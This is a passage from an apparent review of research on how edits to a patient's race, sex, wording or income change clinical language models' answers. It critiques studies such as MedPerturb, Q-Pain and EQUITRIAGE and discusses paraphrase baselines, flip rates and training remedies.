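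Another option is to turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0. When Bellibatlu and colleagues did this, three of the four models they ran on their own computer gave the same answer each time a prompt was repeated, but a model they reached through an online service still gave different answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Aljohani and colleagues turned off random sampling in their triage test and argued that any remaining difference must come from the line they had added. But if a model is almost evenly split on a case, any extra line, even a meaningless one, could change its answer.

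### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

*Compared to What?*, by Zihao Yang and colleagues, compares the effect of swapping a patient's sex with that of harmless rewording. They took 919 MedQA questions for which they judged the patient's sex irrelevant and gave them to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the sex changed 14.9% of the answers, or about 137. Rewording one randomly chosen sentence in each question, with the sex left unchanged, changed 14.1%, or about 130. The difference of about seven answers could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.27$).

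Yang and colleagues note that a tester can change the patient's sex only by changing words. Replacing "he" with "she" changes both the sex and the sequence of words, and the model may respond to either. They borrow a term from causal inference and call such an edit a compound treatment. A tester could safely attribute the whole effect to sex only if it didn't matter how the text expressed the change. Tonneau's team found that the wording clearly does matter for race. A tester could try several wordings and look for an effect that appears in all of them. Yang and colleagues instead measure how much change ordinary rewording produces and check whether the edit produces more.

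Comparing an edit with a harmless paraphrase is fair only if both change about the same amount of text. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase 100 patient cases at five levels of rewording and gave the reworded cases to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), 6% of the model's answers about managing at home flipped, and 14% flipped when it changed 60%. A sex swap may change only one or two words, so comparing it with a heavily reworded case could hide a real effect. Comparing a long edit with a light paraphrase could suggest an effect that isn't there.

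They therefore matched each paraphrase to its edit by the share of tokens changed. In one message, a patient who wrote "28F" complained of a "somewhat intense ache" after sneezing. Swapping the patient's sex changed one of the 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly". Of the 200 paraphrases for edits that swapped or removed the patient's sex, 196 came within half a percentage point of the target share. For edits that rewrote most of the message, the paraphrases often changed too little.

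Two edits of the same length aren't necessarily equivalent. "Somewhat" and "fairly" describe how bad the pain is, so changing them could affect a triage decision more than changing a pronoun. If so, comparing the sex swap with this paraphrase would understate the swap's effect.

The MedQA result also differed for a larger model. On a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the sex swap changed 7.4% of answers and the paraphrase changed 6.0%, a statistically significant gap of about 13 questions ($p = 0.038$). The abstract gives only the result for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some of the 13 changes may have been medically justified, because Yang's team may have included questions unsuitable for a sex swap. If they started from the same 1,273 test questions as Rawat's team, they kept 919, whereas GPT-4 had classified only 671 as suitable.

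The baseline varies a lot between models, so each model needs its own. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tried three kinds of paraphrase on six general multiple-choice tests. The most damaging kind lowered accuracy by an average of 0.38 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. These are net changes in accuracy, so the number of flipped answers could be much higher.

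### MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues' main target was a study that had found models to be more sensitive than people. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, took 100 cases from OncQA and r/AskDocs and edited each in four ways. They swapped the patient's sex, removed it, added hedges such as "maybe", or added "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". GPT-4, two Llama models and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other resource. For comparison, 36 medical students answered the same questions, with three reading each version. (Gourabathina's later benchmark used physicians.)

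Mutual information between the answers given before and after editing was higher for the students than for the models on nearly every question and edit. Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that changes in gender and style influence models more than human experts, possibly because models rely on those cues.

Mutual information was a poor choice for this comparison because it can't be high when nearly all the answers are the same, however stable they are. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended more resources. The students' recommendations on managing at home were much more evenly split. At least part of the gap between the models and the students could therefore come from how often they made each recommendation rather than how often they changed their answers.

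Gourabathina and colleagues' own checks also suggest that the models were sensitive to much more than gender. When they asked the three questions together instead of separately, at temperature 0, between 11% and 21% of answers changed, depending on the model and question. They describe the outputs as largely similar.

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and compared each edit with a matched paraphrase. The five measures were flip rate, mutual information, the two divergences, and a correlation between the original and edited answers. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models make 120 tests. They applied a Bonferroni correction within groups of 12 tests, which divides the significance threshold by 12. Only five tests remained significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model. For answers about managing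 at home, that edit's flip rate was 17 percentage points higher than the paraphrase's.

None of the tests for swapping or removing the patient's sex was significant, even against a much weaker baseline in which Yang and colleagues only added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" to the case. Many of the style edits did exceed that baseline, but they changed far more text than the added sentence did.

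The paraphrase baseline is also much stricter than a check for random variation. Yang and colleagues asked each question ten times and compared the variation between versions with the variation within them. Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of those didn't exceed the paraphrase baseline, including two sex swaps on the larger model. A researcher who checked only for noise would have reported all 14 as real effects. However, the paraphrase test is harder to pass partly because the two checks use different statistics. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the drop from 14 to 2 comes from the baseline itself.

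The reanalysis weakens the claim that the two Llama models were responding to gender in particular, but it doesn't refute all of the original claim. It didn't include GPT-4 or Palmyra-Med, and nobody gave the paraphrases to the medical students. If models change their advice after any rewording and clinicians don't, models are still less stable than clinicians, and a patient could still get worse advice because of how a message is phrased.

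### Q-Pain

Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Pain*, wrote 50 cases in which a patient should receive pain medication, and filled in each with eight combinations of race and sex and a matching first name. They recorded the probability that a model would answer "no", rather than counting its answers. For OpenAI's GPT-3, this probability averaged 26.6% for Black women and 24.8% for white men. They describe Black women as 7% more likely to be refused, which is a relative difference; the absolute difference is 1.8 percentage points.

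Of the 28 pairwise comparisons among the eight groups, 13 were significant after a Bonferroni correction. Yet the probability of "no" never reached 50% for any patient, so GPT-3 would have recommended treatment every time and the flip rate would have been zero. With the older GPT-2, Asian men were most often at a disadvantage. Logé and colleagues suggested that future work add a neutral comparison, such as describing the patient as "green" or "short".

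Yang and colleagues reran the GPT-2 experiment with paraphrases and with an added sentence saying that someone had reviewed the record. They found five significant differences between groups, compared with seven in the original experiment, and Asian men again had the worst results. But rewording alone produced significant changes in 18 of 28 comparisons, and the added sentence produced them for all eight groups. For four of the five differences between groups, the matching paraphrase also had a significant effect.

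This is good evidence that GPT-2's probabilities shifted with almost any change to the text. It is weaker evidence against racial bias, because two effects can both be significant while one is much larger. In one of the five comparisons, the effect of paraphrasing did not reach the corrected significance threshold. That comparison had the largest gap, with GPT-2 2.9 percentage points more likely to refuse Asian men than Hispanic men. Yang and colleagues also ran a signed regression, which compares race and rewording directly, and found no effect of race beyond that of paraphrasing. They ran it only for Black and Asian men against white men, so it didn't test the largest gap.

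Tests of newer models on the same cases have found little evidence of bias. Yang and colleagues report that *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti, 2024) found no significant overall bias in eight later models. Young and Matthews tested 24 model configurations on six cases of their own, and most of the configurations on the Q-Pain cases too. None of their 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six did when the correction covered only one model's comparisons, and in all six the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating than a white man or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

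### Whether the method can detect bias

An overly strict test could miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues checked theirs on cases where they knew what to expect. As a positive control, they swapped the patient's sex and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far above the paraphrase baseline. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no effect and KL divergence was barely significant ($p = 0.046$). The larger model showed no significant effect.

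The positive control shows only that the method can detect a very large effect. In a more demanding check, Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words in 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, then asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for each person's profession. Changing the person from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, which would reduce a 50% probability to about 38%. Most biographies didn't start near 50%, so in the larger model the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase did. A researcher using the flip rate alone might have called that model practically unbiased.

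This success also reveals a weakness in the MedPerturb reanalysis, which had only 100 cases. The JSD result for the larger Qwen3 model corresponds to a t-statistic (the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty) of about 8. That statistic grows with the square root of the number of cases, so an equally strong and equally variable effect in 100 biographies would give about 1.2, which is far from significant. The signed regression would still give about 3, which is significant, but it wasn't among the five measures in the MedPerturb reanalysis. The reanalysis could therefore have missed a gender bias as strong as the one in the biographies.

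Yang and colleagues reanalyzed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 non-medical decisions about people. Changing the person from white to Black raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to take a 50% probability to 73%. None of the 14 demographic changes they tried had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase, but these tests again compared only how far the answers moved, not in which direction. If paraphrases raise the odds of "yes" for some decisions and lower them for others, while changing race raises them for most, the two could move answers equally far even though only the change of race favors a group.

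The paraphrases can distort the comparison in either direction. One long paraphrase of the sneezing message changed "Should I be worried?!" to "should I be worried or consider this urgent?", which could affect a triage decision. Paraphrases that alter the meaning raise the baseline and make real bias harder to detect. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may instead reword a question in a more standard, easier-to-answer form. That would lower the baseline and make ordinary edits look more important than they are.

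JSD and KL divergence were by far the most sensitive of the five measures in Yang and colleagues' simulations, but they require the model's probabilities for each answer. Some companies, including Anthropic, don't provide these probabilities, which also mean little when a model writes a long reply. Testers who can't use them have to count answers instead, which takes many more cases or many repeated runs.

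Testers can at least report how large a bias their results can't rule out. Young and Matthews did this with equivalence tests, which check whether the whole range of plausible differences fits within a margin the researcher chooses. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less conclusive. For 68 of the 238 comparisons, they couldn't rule out a gap of five percentage points in how often a model offered the drug, and for nine they couldn't rule out ten. About half of the configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer it to other patients more often, and a bias against him would have been hard to detect.

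## Edits to the notes that clinical classifiers read

Many early tests of clinical language models used classifiers, which are easier to test than generative models because they normally give the same probability each time they process the same note. The tester therefore doesn't have to separate the effect of an edit from variation between runs. Most of these classifiers were based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and had extra training on medical text.

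### How a small edit can change a decision

A BERT classifier converts a note into a list of numbers, and a small network on top converts that list into a probability, such as the chance that the patient will die in hospital. The developer also sets a threshold, and the classifier flags every patient whose probability is above it. BERT can process only 512 tokens at once, so developers cut long notes into pieces. In *Hurtful Words* (2020), Zhang, Lu and colleagues combined the probabilities for the $n$ pieces of a note as follows:

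$$P=\frac{P_{\max}+P_{\text{mean}}\,(n/c)}{1+n/c}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the highest probability among the pieces, $P_{\text{mean}}$ is the average, and $c$ is a constant that they tuned for each task.

Suppose a note has four pieces with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 25% and 45%, $c$ is 2, and the threshold is 34%. The average is 30%, so

$$P=\frac{0.45+0.30\times 2}{1+2}=0.35$$

and the classifier flags the patient. Now suppose that changing "he" to "she" lowers the last piece from 45% to 41%. The result falls to 33%, and the classifier no longer flags the patient. If the same four-point drop had happened in the first piece, the result would have been 34.3% and the decision would have stayed the same. For a note that scored 60%, neither drop would have mattered.

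The flip rate therefore depends on how many patients score close to the threshold and how sensitive the model is to the edit. A hospital that lowers the threshold to catch more patients can change the flip rate without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on a separate set of patients. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged patients who have the condition) with recall (the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags).

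### Comparing patients and editing their notes

Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model on notes from MIMIC-III, an older version of MIMIC, and used it for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient had pneumonia. Recall differed significantly between men and women in 13 tasks and was higher for men in eight of them. If there were no real differences, about three of the 57 tests would be significant by chance. Most of the gaps involved insurance. Recall for patients on Medicare, the US program mainly for people over 65, differed significantly from recall for another insurance group in 33 tasks and was higher in 28 of them.

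These comparisons involve different patients with different illnesses. Zhang and colleagues suggest, for example, that women may have more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make each illness harder to predict. They consider it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to separate such medical causes from unwanted bias.

Editing the notes avoids this problem because the patients stay the same. In *What Do You See in this Patient?* (2021), van Aken, Herrmann and Löser changed the age, gender or ethnicity in 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and gave every version to three BERT models. The table shows the average predicted risk of death in hospital.

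| Patient described as | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 33.5% | 23.9% | 11.9% |
| Male | 33.3% | 24.5% | 12.1% |
| Transgender | 32.6% | 22.9% | 11.7% |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 33.3% | 24.3% | 12.0% |
| White | 32.9% | 23.5% | 11.9% |
| African American | 32.9% | 23.9% | 11.6% |
| Hispanic | 33.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Asian | 33.0% | 23.8% | 11.8% |

The choice of model affected the predicted risk far more than any of the edits did. PubMedBERT's average predicted risk was almost three times BioBERT's for the same notes, so a threshold that suited one would be wrong for the other. Mentioning any ethnicity lowered the average in all three models. In CORe, adding "White" lowered it by 0.8 percentage points, twice the largest difference between any two ethnicities, so part of the effect may come from adding a word.

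All three models predicted a lower risk for patients described as transgender than for those described as female or male. The training data mentioned only seven transgender patients, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that the lower predictions reflect those patients' relatively young age. If so, the models could underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

Changing the age showed that the models didn't treat ages as points on a scale. For example, they predicted a higher risk of an irregular heartbeat at 73 than at 74, apparently because they had learned about each number separately.

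The diagnosis predictions changed more unevenly. Adding "African American" lowered the probability of many diagnoses in CORe and BioBERT, while in PubMedBERT it raised the probability of high blood pressure and drug abuse. PubMedBERT was slightly more accurate than the other two models and also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity, so a developer choosing among them by accuracy would have picked the most sensitive one. Three models are too few to show that more accurate models are generally more sensitive.

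These averages are hard to translate into decisions because increases for some patients can cancel decreases for others. Van Aken and colleagues reported no flip rates and didn't compare their edits with harmless rewording.

In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, Guevara, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted the labels that changed after edits to the notes. Their classifiers search clinic notes for social circumstances such as unemployment, housing problems or lack of transportation. Among 48 patients whose notes described a circumstance that might call for extra support, the best classifier identified 45, while the diagnostic codes in the records identified one.

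One test for bias used GPT-4 to add race and gender to invented sentences, for example by changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower". The added words changed the labels that a fine-tuned classifier (one with further training on examples of the task) gave to 14.3% of 419 sentences. For ChatGPT, the rate was 21.5%. When the models had to find only circumstances that might call for support, the rates were 9.9% and 18.2% of 253 sentences.

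Guevara and colleagues interpret the lower rates as a sign of less bias. But like the 20.3% in Purkayastha and colleagues' study, these rates come from comparing text with and without a description, and there was no paraphrase baseline. Comparing the descriptions with each other is more informative. In the first task, ChatGPT changed its labels more often when the added description was female than when it was male ($p = 0.01$). This was the only significant difference between groups within either model, and with several such comparisons, it could be due to chance.

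### Race remains detectable without the label

Changing the word "Black" or "white" in a note tests a model's response to that word, but the rest of the note may also reveal the patient's race. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nurses' notes on about 58,000 Black and white patients at two hospitals, then trained models to predict each patient's self-reported race from the remaining text. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 at one hospital and 0.78 at the other. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen white patient, so guessing would give 0.5.

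Some clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others came from what nurses noticed or chose to write. Words for redness and bruising predicted that a patient was white, although nurses should look for both in everyone. "Difficult" and "demanding" predicted that a patient was Black. Among married women at the first hospital, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. After Adam and colleagues removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC at that hospital was still 0.73.

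Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from the edited notes. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The paper concludes that models can detect race where experts can't. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the researchers deliberately chose four notes that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two on which it was unsure, so the model would also have scored about 50%.

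Adam and colleagues simulated how these clues could affect care. They took real notes without race words and invented a treatment that half of the patients needed. They assigned it to eligible white patients more often than to eligible Black patients, then trained a simple word-counting model to predict who received it. When the gap in the training data was 30 percentage points, the model's recommendations for white and Black patients differed by nearly 10 points. This gap was smaller because the model could infer race only imperfectly.

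This model recommended treatment less often for Black patients, but a test that edited only the race label would have measured a flip rate of exactly zero. The model's vocabulary came from notes without race words, so adding "Black" or "white" to a note couldn't change its output. To find the problem, a tester would have to compare recommendations for real Black and white patients with the same need, or edit the indirect clues to race as well. In an example of an indirect edit from Adam and colleagues, adding "Loving and caring, independent with cares" to a note about a mother's visit changed the predicted race from Black to white.

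### Typing errors, abbreviations and synonyms

Clinical notes are full of misspellings and abbreviations that have nothing to do with who the patient is. Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, made seven kinds of edits to characters and nine kinds to words. They tested three models on four tasks:

- finding descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes in the abstracts of clinical trials
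- labeling how a medical problem relates to a test or treatment in patient reports
- deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it
- scoring how similar two sentences are

A single edit lowered scores by about 4 to 9 points out of 100 on average, depending on the model and task. Up to four edits per sample lowered them by about 9 to 15 points. Some of the edits were as minor as a misspelling. ClinicalBERT correctly classified "severe abdominal pain" as contradicting "no apparent residual symptoms", but not when the text read "seveer" and "symtpoms".

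Other edits changed the meaning. One replaced "procedure" with "therapy" as a supposed synonym, and another turned "developed hypotension" into "did not develop hypotension". Ten people with medical training judged a sample of the edited texts. A majority said that 87% of the texts with edits such as misspellings and abbreviations were understandable and had kept their meaning, compared with only 30% of those with deleted words, negation, changed word order or synonyms.

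Moradi and colleagues therefore checked 200 samples by hand for each of those four edits on each task and corrected the labels where necessary. The corrections made the negation edit a directional test, but the reported averages combine it with edits that should have had no effect. The results for misspellings are easier to interpret, and they suggest that van Aken's small demographic effects should be compared with the effects of ordinary noise, although the two studies used different tasks and measures.

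### Training classifiers to ignore irrelevant words

One remedy is to include edited text in the training data. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, used software to search for adversarial edits. On average, character edits lowered scores by 21 points and word edits by 18.9. Training on a mixture of original and edited text improved robustness by 11.3 points, recovering more than half of the loss. Scores on unedited text also rose by 2.4 points.

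A second method, also called adversarial training, trains the classifier against another network that learns to predict an attribute such as gender from the classifier's internal numbers. The classifier learns to make this prediction difficult. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, the number of tasks with a significant gender gap in recall fell only from 13 to 9, and a new classifier could still extract information about gender afterwards.

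A third option is masking, which replaces specific terms with general markers such as "disorder" or "chemical". *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, May 2026) compared masking with training against a second network. The classifier it tested reads article abstracts rather than patient notes and labels the type of study, such as a randomized trial. The label shouldn't depend on the disease, but the standard version missed a randomized trial on eye surgery. It gave the correct label a probability of 45.2%, even though the abstract contained the word "randomized".

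Ming and colleagues replaced 30%, 50% or 100% of the medical terms they had identified in each text with either synonyms ("large intestine cancer" for "colorectal cancer") or different concepts of the same kind, such as bladder cancer. The losses grew with the share of terms replaced and were larger for different concepts than for synonyms. At 30% synonym replacement, the training methods gave fairly similar results. The table shows the most severe test, which replaced every identified term with a different concept and also deleted, inserted or swapped words at random.

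| Training method | F1, original text | F1, edited text | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masking in half of the training articles | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Second network guessing the topic | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking accounted for nearly all of the benefit, and even the combination prevented only about a fifth of the lost labels. The result may also overstate the benefit of masking, because Ming and colleagues used the same software and six categories of terms to choose what to mask and what to replace in the test. The random changes made some sentences hard to read, so part of the remaining loss may reflect damaged text more than reliance on the topic.

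Masking can also remove useful information. The phrase "a 45-year-old man" is a good sign that an article is a case report about one patient. When the combined method trained the classifier to rely less on mentions of animals, the probability it gave the correct label for a veterinary trial about pigs fell from 55.9% to 49.5%, and it missed that label. The same risk applies to patient notes, where sex and age are often medically relevant, and to classifiers that detect drug interactions, where the drug's name may matter.

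### Which findings apply to generative models

Generative models have thresholds too, but they are less visible. A model that must answer "yes" or "no" and always picks the more likely word has a threshold of 50%, and a small edit can push a borderline case across it. Testers who can see the probabilities can set a different threshold. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) did this for models that compare a trial's planned main outcome with the reported one, and cautions that thresholds tuned on a small sample can be unstable and vary between models. The prompted models scored about 10 F1 points below fine-tuned BERT classifiers, so the older kind of model is still competitive on some tasks.

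Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues adapted van Aken's design to eight generative models, which predicted death and length of stay from 166,731 edited versions of intensive care notes. They measured changes in probability and changes in the label separately, which avoids the main weakness of van Aken's averages. The models differed substantially in how consistently they responded to the edits, and standard performance measures didn't show this.

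Indirect clues about race also matter for generative models. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) used summaries of hospital stays to find patterns of internal activity in two of Google's Gemma 2 models that predict a patient's race. Such a pattern doesn't prove that race affects the model's advice. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) looked for individual neurons linked to race but didn't test whether they influence diagnosis or treatment. The evidence is more direct for a clinician's choice of words. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), stigmatizing language, such as writing that a patient "insists" on a symptom instead of "reports" it, shifted nine models toward less thorough care even though the clinical facts were the same.

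The size of an effect in one model doesn't predict its size in another. A four-point loss from one typing error in a 2021 classifier is little guide to how a current chatbot would perform, because the chatbot was trained on far more misspelled text. A larger model isn't necessarily steadier, since ChatGPT changed its labels more often than Guevara's much smaller classifiers.

Only people who can train the model can use the remedies that require retraining. A hospital using a commercial chatbot could still mask words in a note before sending it, for example to a triage model. But removing the patient's race wouldn't remove the clues that Adam and colleagues found.

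## Changing the patient's race, sex, name or income

Patients and hospitals use generative models for many decisions, such as how urgent a case is, which tests to order and whether to refer the patient elsewhere. Changing the patient's race, sex, name or income can affect one of these decisions without affecting the others. Studies differ on how much these changes matter, and sometimes on which group gets worse advice.

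### The first large studies

Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write teaching cases, diagnose patients, plan their treatment and assess them as people. The most extreme result came from the teaching cases, which didn't involve changing a patient's demographics. When asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black Americans, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time, as reported in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of triage by Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026).

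In these swaps, GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for Black patients. But it showed no persistent bias toward any group in its diagnoses and no significant racial bias in its referrals, according to Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who adapted the design for Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, is a much larger study. The version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 covers nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions, and the models gave more than 1.7 million answers about urgency, tests, treatment and mental health. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Patients labeled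 as high-income got more recommendations for CT and MRI scans. However, all the answers come from the same 1,000 cases, and with so many answers even a very small difference can be statistically significant.

The study's best-known figure is that models recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times more often than clinically indicated. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) repeats it in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Because the figure doesn't compare these recommendations with the models' answers to the same cases without a demographic label, it includes any general tendency to recommend the assessments too readily.

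Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) made the more useful comparison in a related study, *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, and found much smaller effects. They gave ten models 100 invented cases of digestive complaints, each in one version without a demographic label and 33 versions with one. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for a homeless Black patient as for the unlabeled patient, and about 1.5 times as high for patients with low incomes and for Black transgender patients. If a model referred 20% of unlabeled patients, odds 1.63 times as high would mean referring 29%. Differences between groups were more frequent for mental health than for the models' answers about the type of bowel disease, further tests and endoscopy.

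### Swapping the patient's sex in emergency triage

US emergency departments commonly use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (needs lifesaving treatment immediately) to 5 (not urgent). For EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews turned 9,346 emergency records from the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data into short vignettes. They made an opposite-sex version of each by changing the stated sex, the pronouns and the first name. Five models rated both versions at temperature 0. The two middle columns of the table are calculated from the paper's flip rates and direction ratios.

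| Model | Rating changed after the swap | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Rating changed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

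Young and Matthews conclude that all five models responded to gender more than random variation could explain. They checked that variation directly only for Gemini, by running 499 cases twice, and two ratings changed. But the last column of the table provides a rough check for every model. Removing the name, age and sex from both versions, and making the pronouns neutral, should leave two identical texts, so any difference between their ratings would be random.

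DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their ratings about as often, or more often, when given identical text again as when the patient's sex was swapped. The comparison isn't exact, because a model's ratings may vary more when the text doesn't give the patient's age. Still, these three models' flip rates are not evidence that the patient's sex affected their ratings.

The direction of the changes is better evidence than the flip rate. Random variation should lower the woman's urgency rating about as often as the man's, but DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 8.2% of pairs and the man in only 3.8%. With 9,346 pairs, that gap of 4.4 percentage points is far too large to be chance, so DeepSeek did respond to the patient's sex even though its flip rate doesn't show it. Nemotron changed nearly four times as many ratings as Gemini, but its gap between the sexes was about the same size, at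 1.8 points against men compared with Gemini's 1.7 points against women.

Young and Matthews say their effects are substantially larger than the one found in a Bordeaux study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions, where patients presented as female got less urgent scores about 2.1% more often. However, they compare that percentage with their own ratios, such as DeepSeek's 2.15 to 1. If the Bordeaux figure is in percentage points, DeepSeek's gap is about twice as large as the Bordeaux gap, and Gemini's is slightly smaller than the Bordeaux gap.

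The gap was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was 4.83 to 1. The physicians in Schulman's study also referred women with chest pain less often, although that result depended heavily on one actress. Men have a higher risk of heart disease at most ages, and a later section covers whether that could justify any of the gap.

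Gemini's gap also grew with the patient's age. It slightly favored women under 45, but among patients 65 and over it rated the woman less urgent 2.13 times as often as the man. Young and Matthews call this the reverse of human bias, because the excess of deaths among women hospitalized with heart attacks is greatest in younger women. Deaths after admission don't measure triage decisions, which weakens the comparison.

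A hospital that checked only patient outcomes would probably have missed DeepSeek's bias. Among patients DeepSeek assigned the same urgency level, the shares of women and men admitted to hospital differed by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### Combining race and sex in emergency triage

Lee and colleagues used 205 public records from the same emergency department. They wrote 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and dropped patients with too little information, which left 190 patients. Seven models rated the urgency of the cases at temperature 0. The ratings differed significantly by race in five models and by sex in three. In all three, women got more urgent ratings on average, the opposite of DeepSeek's result in EQUITRIAGE.

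The most striking gap was in GPT-4o mini's ratings, which averaged 2.38 for Native Hawaiian women and 3.05 for white men. Lee and colleagues call this nearly a full level of urgency, but it is two-thirds of one. They also write that white men were the least favored group in every model, but their table shows this only for Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, plus a tie with Asian men in Claude 3 Sonnet. The other four models gave their least urgent ratings to American Indian patients, Black men or Native Hawaiian men.

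Lee and colleagues also don't seem to have compared all the models on the same cases. Ratings are whole numbers, so an average over 190 patients must be a whole number divided by 190. Every average for Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini fits this. The other averages instead fit 65 patients for GPT-4o mini, 60 for Claude 3 Haiku, 44 for GPT-4o and 42 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee and colleagues don't explain why.

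The results for Gemini and o3-mini, the two models with no significant differences, appear to include all 190 patients, while the results for all three models with a significant sex difference appear to leave some out. If the 12 versions of each missing patient all got the same rating, leaving those patients out would exaggerate the gaps. In that case, including them would shrink GPT-4o mini's gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men from 0.66 of a level to about 0.23.

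### Adding one social fact

Aljohani and colleagues tested how models triage 352 children's emergency records when one line is added at a time. They first ran each of their ten open models five times on the same cases. Seven models gave the same ratings every time, so random variation can't explain later changes in their ratings. The researchers dropped one of the other three, a small version of MedGemma, because it gave the same rating in all five runs for under 4% of cases.

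Lines about race or language changed 19% of ratings from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, 53% from OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B and 72% from a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma. More than half of MedGemma's ratings moved by two levels or more. In the tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, a MedGemma model of the same size had been the least affected by changes in tone, so a model that is stable under one kind of edit may not be stable under another.

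Each of these rates comes from comparing the original record with a version that has an added line. The table sets opposite facts side by side for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Added line | Rated less urgent than without it | Rated more urgent than without it |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| High-income neighborhood | 14.5% | 1.7% |
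| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Describing the child as white or Black had similar effects. The two housing lines changed similar shares of ratings, 18.8% and 18.2%, but in opposite directions. Nearly all the changes for stable housing were toward less urgency, and most of those for homelessness were toward more, a difference that flip rates alone would not show. The model showed the same pattern for income and language. A child from a comfortable home was therefore more likely to wait too long, though raising every homeless child's urgency could delay care for sicker children.

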